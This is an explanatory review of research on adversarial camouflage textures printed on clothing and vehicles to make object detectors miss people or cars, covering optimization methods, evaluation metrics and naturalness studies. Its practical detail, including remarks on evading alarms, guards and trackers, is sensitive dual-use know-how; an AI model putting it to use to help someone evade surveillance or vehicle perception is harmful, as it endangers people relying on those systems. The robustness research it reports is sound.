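# Natural-looking adversarial camouflage textures for clothing and vehicles

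## What an adversarial texture is and how it differs from a patch

An adversarial camouflage texture is a pattern that covers the whole surface of a garment or vehicle and causes an object detector, a program that finds people and cars in camera images, to miss the wearer or the vehicle. It should work from many directions and look to people like an ordinary print or paint scheme. Research groups, mostly at universities, design these patterns on a computer, print them on cloth or car stickers, and film the result.

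### From an image to a list of boxes

An object detector takes in an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, describe the steps for YOLOv2, a popular detector that needs only a single pass through a neural network. The network reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser, so a picture 416 pixels square becomes 13 by 13 cells. Every cell yields five predictions. Each prediction gives the position of a box's centre, its width and height, the probability that it holds any object (the "objectness"), and a score for each class. That makes 845 candidate boxes, nearly all of them useless. Software discards the boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold the operator picks, and where several remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps the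 one with the highest confidence.

Some detectors are laid out differently. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object and then classifies each one, and the DETR family predicts boxes with a transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But they all attach scores to boxes, and somebody has to choose a cut-off. The wearer evades detection if every box that fits them scores below the cut-off. Since the network computes these scores from the pixels by differentiable steps, an attacker can use calculus to find which way to change each pixel to lower them.

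### Adversarial examples, on screens and on cloth

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained model get it wrong. The attack leaves the model unchanged, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022, *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*). In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too faint for a person to notice could make image classifiers (models that put one label on a whole picture) give wrong answers. In the best-known illustration, adding a little noise to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone, and found that a large fraction were still misclassified.

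That test was easy, though, because the sheet was flat and directly facing the camera. Faint noise is lost in conditions much harsher than these. Printers lose fine detail, daylight shifts the colours, and a camera ten metres away blurs neighbouring dots together. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* that a pattern for the physical world has to be plainly visible, so designers give up on invisible changes and look for a pattern that a printer can produce and a camera can pick up.

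The designer of a digital attack can hide it by limiting how much the image changes, but a pattern on a jacket is visible to everyone, so the designer can at best make it look like something people already wear. Wei and colleagues describe a trilemma between effectiveness, stealthiness (people do not notice the attack) and robustness (it keeps working as conditions change), because existing methods usually give up some of one to get another.

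### Why a patch on the chest fails from the side

An adversarial patch is a pattern that is optimized to cause a model error and covers one bounded area, such as a square on the chest or a board held in the hands. An adversarial texture has the same purpose but covers most or all of the object's surface.

When a person with a square patch on the chest faces a fixed camera, the camera records the whole pattern. If the person turns 60 degrees, foreshortening halves the patch's width and the curve of the ribs hides part of it. From 90 to 270 degrees the patch is out of view, so for at least half of the circle the detector receives images of an ordinary clothed person.

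In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) filmed three people turning a full circle two metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 labelled frames per garment. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of frames in which YOLOv2 failed to find the person, averaged over nine confidence thresholds. Shirts with a single patch worked when the wearer faced the camera but lost their effect as the wearer turned away. They call this the "segment-missing" problem, because the camera captures only a segment of a pattern that needs to be seen whole.

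Repeating the patch all over the shirt helps less than one might expect, because a camera at an arbitrary angle then captures the left half of one copy and the right half of the next. Hu and colleagues measured this by pasting patterns onto photographs and scoring YOLOv2 by average precision, a summary of detection quality that was 1.0 for the unaltered pictures. The patch of Thys and colleagues lowered the score to 0.35 when pasted whole, but a window cut at random from a tiled sheet of the same patch lowered it only to 0.83, and random colours gave 0.96. Hu and colleagues designed their own pattern, AdvTexture, so that any piece of it works by itself, and a randomly cut window of it gave a score of 0.36. When people wearing AdvTexture turned around, its success rate was close to 1 from the front and back but fell near 90 and 270 degrees, where the body is side-on and little cloth is visible.

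Plain tiling does better in more recent tests. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, tested patches and their tiled versions on rendered images against YOLOv5. Tiling raised the success rate of the patch of Thys and colleagues from 13% to 62%, and those of two newer patch designs, T-SEA and AdvReal, from 41% to 95% and from 73% to 97%. AdvTiles itself, a camouflage texture for shirt and trousers, reached 97.5%. These results suggest that much of the success comes from covering more of the clothing, and that the main argument for a purpose-built texture is how it looks. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, point out that a dog's head on the front of a T-shirt looks natural but dogs' heads all over it look weird.

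The literature uses the two terms inconsistently. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), for instance, classifies patterns mapped onto 3D vehicle models as patches. Coverage helps distinguish the two, and by that criterion a patch repeated over a whole shirt counts as a texture, though a poor one.

### The general problem as a formula

Papers on clothing and papers on cars write the task down with different symbols, but it is the same task:

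$$T^{*}=\arg\min_{T\in\mathcal{A}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\varphi,\,\ell,\,b}\Big[\,s\big(I(T;\varphi,\ell,b)\big)\Big]$$

- $T$ is the texture, a flat image full of colours, and $T^{*}$ is the best one.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of textures whose appearance the designer accepts, for example blotches in four army colours.
- $\varphi$ is the view (the camera's direction, height and distance), $\ell$ is the light, and $b$ is the background.
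- $I(T;\varphi,\ell,b)$ is the picture that results when an object with texture $T$ stands in that scene. During the design a graphics program has to produce it.
- $s$ is the confidence the detector gives to the target. Wang and colleagues use the "person" score of whichever box overlaps the true one most, and the 2023 paper by Hu and colleagues does the same. Thys and colleagues used the highest objectness anywhere in the image.
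- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over views, lights and backgrounds drawn at random.

The designer searches the patterns that look acceptable for the one that leaves the detector least confident on average. Instead of using a hard set $\mathcal{A}$, some designers add a penalty for unprintable or unnatural patterns to the quantity they minimize, which is how Nguyen and colleagues write the general form. Unlike a hard limit, a penalty lets the optimizer accept a slightly uglier pattern if it evades detection slightly better.

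The averaging step has a name, Expectation over Transformation (EoT), and it comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Earlier methods optimized one picture, and the effect often disappeared when the picture rotated or the light changed. Athalye and colleagues put those changes inside the optimization. Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so each step draws a batch at random (40 renderings in their work on 3D objects), averages the loss over the batch, and moves the colours of the texture a little in the direction that improves it. Then it draws new views and repeats. Their aim was to make a classifier output a chosen wrong label $y_t$, so they maximized

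$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))-\lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\rVert_2\big]$$

where $x$ is the original texture, $x'$ the altered one, and $t$ a random transformation, which can include the entire step of rendering a 3D object. The second term measures how far the two differ in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match what people perceive, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference costs. So the appearance constraint was closeness to one given texture. A clothing designer has more freedom, since nobody expects a shirt to look like one particular shirt.

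A texture can score very well on average over the full circle of viewing angles and still fail every time from one direction, leaving the wearer detectable to a camera there. The average also depends on which views the designer chose to sample. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a stronger change to the object's colours. A texture that must work from all sides, at all distances and in all weathers therefore tends to become more conspicuous, which makes it harder to keep it looking natural.

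A UV map connects the flat image $T$ to the curved surface of the shirt. The image holds the surface's colours, and a pair of coordinates, $u$ and $v$, links each point on the surface to a place in the image. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for cars. For a given camera position, the renderer finds the UV coordinates for each pixel of the picture, looks up the colours there, and pastes the finished car over a background from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. For clothing, Hu and colleagues (2023) laid out the UV map as the flat pieces from which a tailor sews the garment, so the optimized image could be printed on fabric and cut out.

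All of this assumes that the designer can compute how the detector's score changes when a pixel changes. This is possible in the white-box setting, where the designer has the detector's structure and weights, but an actual surveillance operator is unlikely to release the weights. In the black-box setting, the designer can at most submit images and read the detector's outputs. Wei and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which is to train a substitute model, optimize against it, and rely on the result also working against the real detector. They also list a grey-box setting, where the designer knows the structure but not the weights. The textures named so far all come from white-box optimization. Where these papers give black-box figures, those figures come from testing a pattern made against one detector on another.

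### A turtle, a cardboard square, then shirts and cars

Athalye and colleagues optimized the colours of a 3D model of a turtle, had it 3D-printed in full colour, and took 100 photographs of it from many viewpoints. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of them, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be labelled "espresso" got that label in 59 photographs. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, calls this perhaps the first adversarial texture on a complex 3D shape that kept working from different angles. However, the turtle was a rigid object, and its texture was meant to make a classifier give the wrong label, which is a different goal from making a detector report nothing.

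Thys and colleagues pursued that goal with people. Their patch was a printed square about 40 centimetres on a side, held in front of the body. They pasted it digitally onto photographs of pedestrians with random rotation (up to 20 degrees), size, noise, brightness and contrast, and changed its pixels to reduce three quantities: YOLOv2's objectness score, the distance of the colours from what a printer can produce, and the roughness of the image. On digitally patched test photographs, the detector still found 26% of the people it had found before. With a square of random noise instead, it found 87%. With patches designed to lower only the "person" score, it found 78%, because the label tended to change to another class while the box remained. One pattern designed to lower both the class score and objectness resembled a teddy bear. They also filmed printed patches but did not count detections;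 the footage suggested that the position of the square mattered a good deal. They expected that, with a good simulation of clothing, the method could produce a T-shirt print.

Xu and colleagues printed such a shirt in 2020 and modelled how the cloth wrinkles. AdvTexture followed in 2022 with whole dresses and skirts. Hu and colleagues made camouflage suits with a pattern called AdvCaT in 2023, and Wang and colleagues made their own in 2026. Researchers working on vehicles over the same period met the same obstacle, though cars are easier in one respect because they do not wrinkle. As *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) recounts, flat stickers fail when the viewpoint changes, so researchers moved to optimizing the paint of the entire car in 3D.

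These groups nearly always give robustness testing as their reason. The operators of a surveillance system would want to know if a printed shirt could stop it from raising an alarm. Thys and colleagues have burglars in mind, and the vehicle papers raise concerns about driverless cars. Artists and designers had earlier made objects by hand, without optimization, to avoid recognition. Nguyen and colleagues list a scarf by the studio Hyphen-Labs meant to confuse vision software, and a 200-dollar mask of the artist Leo Selvaggio's own face. They judge that such objects usually work only on simple algorithms. Military concealment is the oldest motive for camouflage and the least documented one here. AdvTiles comes partly from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, although it gives surveillance cameras as its target. It also describes itself as "a step toward the practical deployment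 of adversarial attacks in the real world", which is an unusual aim for robustness testing.

### A ghillie suit, a bedsheet and a random print

A ghillie suit, the shaggy outfit that snipers and hunters wear, may well hide its wearer from a detector, but it is not an adversarial texture. It imitates vegetation and breaks up the outline of the body, so people miss the wearer too, and nobody optimized it against a model. In a white corridor, it would not hide the wearer from people and would probably do little against the detector.

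A plain sheet over the head can also defeat a detector, by covering the head, arms and legs that the detector depends on. A simple way to tell this effect from that of an adversarial texture is to change only the colours, keeping the shape and material the same. The sheet should work about as well in blue as in grey, but an adversarial texture should stop working if its colours are rearranged at random, because its effect depends entirely on their arrangement.

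A random camouflage print is a harder case because it has the same colours and style as an adversarial texture. It still falls outside the definition because its pattern is not optimized. Printing a thousand random patterns and keeping the one that evades best would count as optimization, though a slow form of it. Even without optimization, a random print can sometimes evade detection. In rendered tests by viewing angle, Wang and colleagues found that a random camouflage suit evaded YOLOv5 in 24% of images from the front and 49% from the side, at 90 degrees. At that side angle, it beat every untiled patch in the comparison as well as AdvTexture (46%), and only AdvCaT (77%) and AdvTiles (96%) did better. The detector was probably already weak on those side-on renderings, so that any busy suit would have benefited.

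In other tests, random prints almost never evaded detection. Hu and colleagues' AdvCaT study measured a success rate of about 1% against Faster R-CNN in rendered images and 0% on a real garment, compared with 86% for the optimized garment. The baseline can therefore be anywhere from zero to one half, depending on the detector, the angle and the quality of the images. Without a random-pattern control, meaning the same garment or vehicle in a similar but unoptimized pattern, a reader cannot tell how much of the evasion the optimization produced.

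## What counts as evading a detector

A detector rarely gives a clear yes or no. It may draw a box around only a person's legs, a box twice as big as it should be, or a perfect box with a confidence of 0.45. Whether the wearer has evaded it depends on two cut-offs that the tester chooses, one for how well the box must fit and one for confidence. The choice can move a published success rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

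### Overlap, confidence and the attack success rate

The tester judges a predicted box by comparing it with the true one. For filmed clothing, someone draws the true box by hand. For digital attacks, testers usually treat the detector's own boxes on the unaltered picture as the truth, according to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

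The standard measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the area they cover together. It is 0 if they do not touch and 1 if they coincide. Suppose a person's true box is 100 by 200 pixels and lies wholly inside a predicted box of 200 by 250:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{100\times 200}{200\times 250}=\frac{20{,}000}{50{,}000}=0.4$$

The detector has clearly detected someone, but its box overlaps the person with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. The person is therefore recorded as hidden if the tester requires an IoU of 0.5, but as found if the tester requires only 0.1.

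In the AdvCaT paper, Hu and colleagues first drop every predicted box whose overlap (IoU) with the true box is below a threshold $\tau_{\text{IoU}}$. The attack succeeds on an image if all the remaining boxes have a confidence below a second threshold, $\tau_{\text{conf}}$. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images on which the attack succeeds. Hu and colleagues mostly set $\tau_{\text{IoU}}$ to 0.1 and $\tau_{\text{conf}}$ to 0.5. Raising either threshold can't add detections, so it can't lower the ASR on a fixed set of images.

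### Precision, recall and AP@0.5

Older papers often report average precision instead, which is calculated from precision and recall. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of people that the detector finds. If the tester counts every person, the ASR is 100% minus the recall.

For example, a set of photographs shows four people. The detector draws correct boxes around three of them, with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and misses the fourth. It also draws a false box with a confidence of 0.8. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, it finds two of the four people, so the ASR is 50%. At 0.3, it finds three, so the ASR is 25%.

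Average precision (AP) avoids choosing a confidence threshold. The tester sorts the boxes by confidence, goes down the list, and notes the precision each time the recall rises. In the example the precision is 1, then 2/3, then 3/4, and each step adds a quarter to the recall:

$$\text{AP}=\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac23+\tfrac34\right)\approx 0.60$$

Some benchmarks average the precision at equally spaced levels of recall instead, as *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) explains. AP@0.5 is the AP when a box needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to be correct, and a lower value means a stronger attack. (With several classes, the mean of their APs is the mAP.)

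Without the false box, the AP in the example would be 0.75. A pattern that only caused that false box, without hiding anyone, would therefore look like a fairly effective attack. *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) lists this as a shortcoming of AP, since a fake face that appears on the patch itself counts as a false positive.

### How the overlap threshold changes the ranking

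Hu and colleagues tested several patterns against Faster R-CNN on rendered images and varied only the IoU threshold. The patches in their comparison are tiled over the clothes, and NatPatch is another group's natural-looking patch. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Pattern | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.1 | IoU 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Random camouflage | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
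| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 85.97 | 75.80 | 72.27 | 69.33 |
| NatPatch | 67.40 | 45.41 | 43.66 | 42.47 |
| AdvTexture | 99.98 | 87.05 | 21.73 | 1.44 |
| AdvCaT | 99.52 | 99.40 | 99.21 | 95.18 |

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, AdvTexture is the best pattern in the table. At 0.1 it does worse than both patches, and at 0.01 it does barely better than random camouflage. The difference between the 0.5 and 0.1 columns shows that in 78% of the images, Faster R-CNN output a confident "person" box whose IoU with the true box was between 0.1 and 0.5. AdvTexture therefore mostly made the box less accurate without preventing the detection. AdvCaT's success rate stays between 95.18% and 99.52% at every threshold, so in nearly all of its images Faster R-CNN put no confident box on the person.

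This table comes from the AdvCaT paper, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but four of its researchers also made AdvTexture, so they were marking down their own earlier work. The paper explains that the 0.5 convention comes from photographs of crowds, where a loose threshold could match a box to the wrong person. That risk is small with one rendered person per picture. The paper avoids 0.01 because a stray box that barely touches the person can then decide the result.

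The effect depends heavily on the detector. In *VFACamou*, a paper on camouflage against drones, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with people in many poses. Against Faster R-CNN, AdvTexture's rate again rose with the threshold, from 8% at 0.01 to 62% at 0.5. Against YOLOv8, the rate stayed between 27% and 28% at every threshold. A few of the paper's rates fall by a point or two as the threshold rises, which cannot happen on identical images. Presumably each column comes from a new random set of renderings, and if so, differences that small mean little.

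### A missing box, a wrong label and extra boxes

Yan and colleagues count it as evasion if the detector draws no confident box near the person, or if it draws one with a label other than "person". The two outcomes may be equally good for a burglar, because an alarm set to respond to people ignores a box marked "dog". But a driverless car should brake for a dog too, so the difference matters there. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) reports separate rates for hiding an object and for changing its label, because average precision and average recall do not distinguish between them.

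Cao and colleagues argue that the usual measures overstate how well a patch hides a pedestrian. In their examples, the detector marked people with adversarial patches using several overlapping partial boxes, or one box around the upper body. None of these boxes reached an IoU of 0.5, so the mAP fell nearly to zero and the attacks counted as successes under ASR, yet a car would still have stopped. Under their replacement, the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR), a person counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the true one at all.

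That is as strict as an overlap rule can be, but they combine it with a lenient rule for images, which counts the whole image as a success if one person in it is hidden. The first rule lowers the success rate and the second raises it. A T-SEA patch optimized against YOLOv2 and tested on YOLOv3 scored 52% by ASR and 36% by PASR, while one optimized against YOLOv3 and tested on YOLOv4 scored 30% by ASR and 35% by PASR. PASR can therefore be higher or lower than ASR, and the two can't be converted into each other.

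Extra boxes are easy to overlook in a table of success rates. Wang and colleagues report precision and recall alongside the ASR, so the number of extra boxes can be estimated. Tiled AdvReal and AdvTiles have almost the same ASR against YOLOv5, but the precision figures imply about 300 false "person" boxes per thousand people for tiled AdvReal and about 75 for AdvTiles, compared with 20 for random camouflage. The AdvTiles estimate is uncertain because its precision of 24.8% has a margin of 11 points. Some of these boxes may be misplaced boxes on the wearer's own body. Tiled AdvReal could still set off an alarm in up to three pictures out of ten, and a guard would probably go and look.

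### What an ordinary suit would have scored

Every detector misses some people, whatever they are wearing, and those misses inflate a raw attack success rate (ASR). In the side-on renderings by Wang and colleagues, random camouflage scored 49% and AdvCaT 77%, so the optimization accounts for at most about 28 points of AdvCaT's result. With the camera nine metres away, AdvCaT scored 29.1%, below random camouflage at 32.2%. With the camera raised by 15 degrees, AdvCaT scored 20.5% and random camouflage 22.7%. Without a random-camouflage control, a researcher testing AdvCaT at nine metres would wrongly credit the pattern with a 29% success rate.

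The control has to be tested against the same detector and in the same views as the adversarial texture, so a single control figure for a whole study isn't enough. Wang and colleagues give 12.8% for random camouflage overall, which is lower than every rate they list by distance or angle. The overall figure must come from a different mix of camera positions or different settings, so it can't be subtracted from the rate at 90 degrees. Against the six detectors in the AdvCaT paper, random camouflage never got above 6%.

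Some papers don't include ordinary clothes as a control in their main comparison. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) made a shirt, trousers and hat to evade cameras that look down from 40 to 70 degrees. They compared the outfit only with four other adversarial designs. All four did much better as the camera rose, and the weakest went from 7% at 40 degrees to 53% at 70. Since the four patterns are unrelated, the shared improvement is probably because YOLOv3 is poor at recognizing people from overhead. If so, any clothes would achieve part of the new outfit's 96% at 70 degrees.

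### A missed frame and a missed person

A person hidden in nine out of ten frames of a video has still been detected, so Zhou and colleagues report two rates. The first is the share of frames in which the detector misses the wearer, averaged over the videos. The second, the non-detection rate, is the share of videos in which the detector never finds the wearer.

On 2,160 rendered walking videos their outfit evaded YOLOv3 in 94.7% of frames but throughout only 73.6% of videos. On 200 clips of real garments, the figures were 86.2% and 39.6%, so in three clips out of five the detector caught the wearer at least once. (Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A frame counts as missed if either the confidence or the overlap is low, but the video measure, as they write it, requires both to be low in every frame.)

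The rendered result is still far better than it would be if the frames were independent. With a 94.7% chance of a miss on each frame, a 100-frame clip would then pass without a detection less than once in 200 times. The outfit's failures must therefore be concentrated in certain videos. Each simulated video keeps the camera at one angle, so the outfit probably evades detection for the whole video from some directions but not from others.

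Optimizing for whole sequences seems to matter more for the video measure than for the frame measure. When Zhou and colleagues switched it off, the real garments still evaded detection in 71.3% of frames, but only 4.2% of clips had no detections.

Which rate is more relevant depends on what happens after detection. Many systems pass the boxes to a tracker, which links them into paths and bridges short gaps. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) examined this for driverless cars in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. With commonly recommended settings at 30 frames a second, the tracker drops an object only after 60 frames without a matching box, which they equate with the attacker having a success rate of at least 98%. It also starts tracking a new object only after the detector finds it in six frames. So an ASR of 90% could be of very little use to someone the system is already tracking. Someone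 who is already hidden from the detector when they walk into view is better off, because an isolated detection would not start a track, even though the non-detection rate would count that video as a failure.

### One texture, four success rates

Four groups have tested AdvCaT and AdvTexture on rendered people, with these results:

| Test by | Detector | Confidence and IoU thresholds | Images | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
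|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0.5 and 0.1 | One person from 37 angles | 21.7% | 99.2% |
| Yan and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0.5 and 0.1 | Many poses | 12.1% | 3.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 0.3 and 0.1 | Walking, seen from above | 80.7% | 40.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | YOLOv5 | Not given in the main paper | Varied weather and light | 96.9% (tiled) | 73.6% |

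The top two rows use the same detector and thresholds, yet AdvCaT drops from 99.2% to 3.6%. The change of poses may explain some of that drop. It may also matter that a competitor ran the test in the last three rows, using its own 3D figures and its own copy of the pattern, and had no particular reason to make the pattern perform well.

To compare two published rates, a reader needs to know both thresholds, the detector and whether the pattern was made for it, the poses and camera positions, and how a random pattern scored under the same conditions. The reader also needs to know whether the rate counts frames or whole videos, and how many separate recordings it is based on. Hu and colleagues' 86% for a real AdvCaT garment, for instance, is based on 192 frames from six videos of three people. Neighbouring frames look much alike, so a difference of a few points from another garment could easily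 be due to who was wearing it.

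## What counts as looking natural

A success rate measures only a texture's effect on the detector, not how natural it looks to people. The meaning of "natural" also varies between papers. In some it means that the pattern resembles a familiar kind of print or paint, in others that it blends into the background, and in others that it does not make people who see it suspicious.

### Familiar prints, matching backgrounds and suspicious guards

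The AdvCaT paper uses "natural" to mean looking like a familiar print. Hu and colleagues chose camouflage because it has become an ordinary pattern for clothes, although it was originally meant to conceal people outdoors. They imitate "digital" camouflage, which consists of small rectangles in a few colours. Their argument doesn't depend on whether the pattern conceals anyone from human eyes.

Most people would expect camouflage to blend in with its surroundings. Wang and colleagues describe DE-DAC, a 2023 method that generates clothing textures to match the surrounding scene. They say that its tests were mostly digital and that it is difficult to use in the physical world. One difficulty is that clothing matched to a hedge no longer matches the surroundings when the wearer walks into a car park.

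*Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021), which introduced NatPatch, focuses on avoiding suspicion because a natural-looking patch could fool a detector without alerting people. Whether a patch raises suspicion depends on the observer and the occasion as much as on the pattern.

Woodland camouflage is a familiar pattern, but it does not blend in at an office. Colleagues would notice it, though most would think it an odd choice of clothing rather than an attempt to fool the security cameras. A loud holiday shirt on a beach is even easier to see but less suspicious, because people wear such shirts there. The same shirt would attract attention at a funeral. A camouflage pattern covering a car may be as familiar as the one on the shirt, but most private cars are a single colour, so in city traffic other drivers would stare and a witness would remember it. Someone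 lying under a hedge in a ghillie suit blends in very well, but anyone who found them would want an explanation.

Someone trying to get past both a camera and a guard needs to avoid suspicion, but participants in rating studies mostly judge something closer to whether the pattern looks familiar.

### What 93 people thought of the AdvCaT shirt

Hu and colleagues recruited 93 people aged 18 to 57 and showed them eight pictures of T-shirts in random order on one scrollable page. All eight used the same computer model of a shirt, so only the pattern differed. Each person rated each shirt from 1 ("not natural at all") to 7 ("very natural").

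| Pattern on the T-shirt | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary print | 6.08 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary camouflage | 5.05 | 1.39 |
| AdvCaT | 4.89 | 1.39 |
| NatPatch | 2.54 | 1.23 |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 2.05 | 1.06 |
| T-shirt pattern of Xu and colleagues | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| AdvTexture, made against YOLO | 1.72 | 0.98 |
| AdvTexture, made against Faster R-CNN | 1.69 | 0.95 |

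AdvCaT scored more than two points higher than the other adversarial patterns, which is far too much to be chance. The more informative comparison is with ordinary camouflage, which scored 0.16 points higher than AdvCaT. With 93 raters, each of those two means is uncertain by about 0.14, so the optimization seems to have done little harm to the look of the camouflage. Ordinary camouflage scored 1.03 points below the ordinary print, so most of the 1.19-point gap between AdvCaT and the print comes from AdvCaT being camouflage.

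This is good evidence that AdvCaT looks like a familiar print, but weak evidence about whether wearing it would arouse suspicion, because people rated pictures of T-shirts rather than somebody walking through a lobby. They also saw AdvCaT next to five patterns that they found very strange, which probably raised its ratings. The clothes in the filmed tests also included trousers, and matching camouflage from neck to ankle is more unusual than a camouflage T-shirt.

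NatPatch's low rating also calls for some caution. Hu and colleagues tiled the rival patches in their detection tests. If they did the same here, people were rating a shirt covered in copies of a picture designed to appear once.

### Ratings of patterned cars

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, ran a much larger study on vehicles. They first reviewed 48 papers on physical attacks and found 20 that claimed their attack was natural or stealthy. Of those, 11 included no experiment to support the claim (13, according to the supplement's list). Five used human raters, but the questions were quite different. According to Li and colleagues, raters in one chose between "natural and realistic" and "not natural or realistic", those in another gave a score from 1 to 10, and those in a third said which object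 they recognized. None of the five seems to have asked whether anybody would be suspicious.

The Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) benchmark consists of 2,688 pictures of a car in the CARLA simulator. The car appears in seven finishes: one plain, one harmlessly decorated, and five from the published attacks CAMOU, MeshAdv, AdvCam, UPC and DAS. Each finish is shown in 384 conditions, which combine two backgrounds, day and night, eight directions, four camera elevations and three distances from 5 to 10 metres.

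The raters were 126 people from a university campus, with an average age of 22. Each viewed 320 pictures for 2.5 seconds each while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. After each picture, they rated it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The instructions were to consider whether it was "natural and beautiful", so an ugly but ordinary car would presumably have scored lower.

The plain car's naturalness score averaged 3.93. MeshAdv scored highest of the five attacks, averaging 2.77, although AdvCam and DAS were the ones presented as more natural-looking than their rivals.

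Three of the attacks, UPC, AdvCam and DAS, hide their pattern in a familiar picture, such as a bird, a smile or the cartoon character Pikachu. A cat worked best. Switching to it raised the ratings by 5% to 8%, or at most about 0.2 points, which is much less than the gap between these cars and a plain one. In a follow-up with 28 people, half judged which pictures were more natural by themselves, and preferred a flower, a bird and a cat. The other half judged which would be more natural on a car, and preferred the cat, a dog and Pikachu. A picture that looks natural by itself therefore doesn't necessarily look natural on a car. This casts doubt on the case for naturalness made in 11 of the 20 papers, which is that the attack closely imitates a natural image.

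Viewing conditions affected the ratings more than the pattern did. Changing only the angle, distance or light raised ratings by up to 35%, and cars looked more natural from further away and in brighter light. Viewing conditions could also change the ranking. UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but less natural at 10 metres and from some directions. A designer can therefore make almost any pattern look the most natural by publishing one photograph from a good angle. Li and colleagues recommend rating ten pictures of each pattern, from five directions and two elevations.

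The background had no measurable effect. This doesn't show that blending in has no value, because none of the attacks aimed to match either of the two backgrounds, a crossroads and a car park.

The eye tracker comes closest to measuring whether a pattern attracts attention. People gave lower ratings when their gaze stayed on the vehicle. DAS is designed to evade human attention, yet Li and colleagues found no difference in how people looked at DAS cars and cars with other attacks. However, raters who know they are judging a picture probably look at it differently from a distracted pedestrian.

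The raters didn't agree very well. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), they scored 0.22. This rose to 0.34 after Li and colleagues removed the ratings that fitted worst with the rest, but removing such ratings raises agreement almost automatically. Each picture kept at least ten ratings, so the averages are much steadier than any one person's opinion. Still, a small difference between two patterns means very little in a study with a handful of raters.

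### Can software do the rating?

Recruiting raters is slow, so a program that predicts their ratings would be useful. Li and colleagues compared 13 existing measures with their human ratings, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure puts the pictures in the same order as people do and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The best measure, at 0.46, was SSIM, a standard formula that compares the structure of the patterned picture with that of a clean one. LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network extracts from the two pictures, reached only 0.11.

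They then trained their own network on the ratings and the gaze recordings. Its correlation was 0.75 on new pictures from the same simulator, 0.55 on a type of attack absent from its training, and only 0.43 on 504 photographs of a toy car with paper patterns stuck to it.

Li and colleagues suggest that measures like LPIPS do badly because adversarial patterns corrupt the features these measures rely on. If they are right, optimizing a texture for a high automatic naturalness score may produce a pattern that evades the detector and scores well without looking natural.

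### Does looking natural make a texture weaker?

Many researchers assume that a natural look has to cost some attack strength. The argument needs four premises:

1. Some patterns lower the detector's confidence more than others.
2. Requiring a natural look rules out some patterns.
3. The best pattern in a smaller collection cannot be stronger than the best in a larger collection that contains it.
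4. The patterns that the requirement rules out include all of the strongest ones.

The conclusion is that the best natural texture is weaker than the best texture of any kind. If $L(T)$ is the average confidence that the designer minimizes, and $\mathcal{A}$ is again the set of acceptable textures, the first three premises give only

$$\min_{T\in\mathcal{A}}L(T)\;\ge\;\min_{T}L(T)$$

which allows the two sides to be equal. Everything depends on premise 4, and that is an empirical claim. It has some plausibility, since optimizers without a style constraint tend to produce garish patterns, and a pattern that must survive printing and distance needs bold shapes.

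The objection is that a great many patterns may work about equally well, so that some of them happen to look natural. Take a print with 500 blotches, each in one of four colours. There are about $10^{301}$ ways to colour it. If only one in $10^{100}$ of them evaded the detector, that would still leave $10^{201}$ to choose from, all of them in the same four colours. A designer also doesn't need the strongest pattern in existence, because pushing a confidence from 0.2 down to 0.1 gains nothing if the alarm threshold is 0.5. (The designer does still have to find one of the patterns that work, and a large number of them doesn't guarantee that the optimizer will.)

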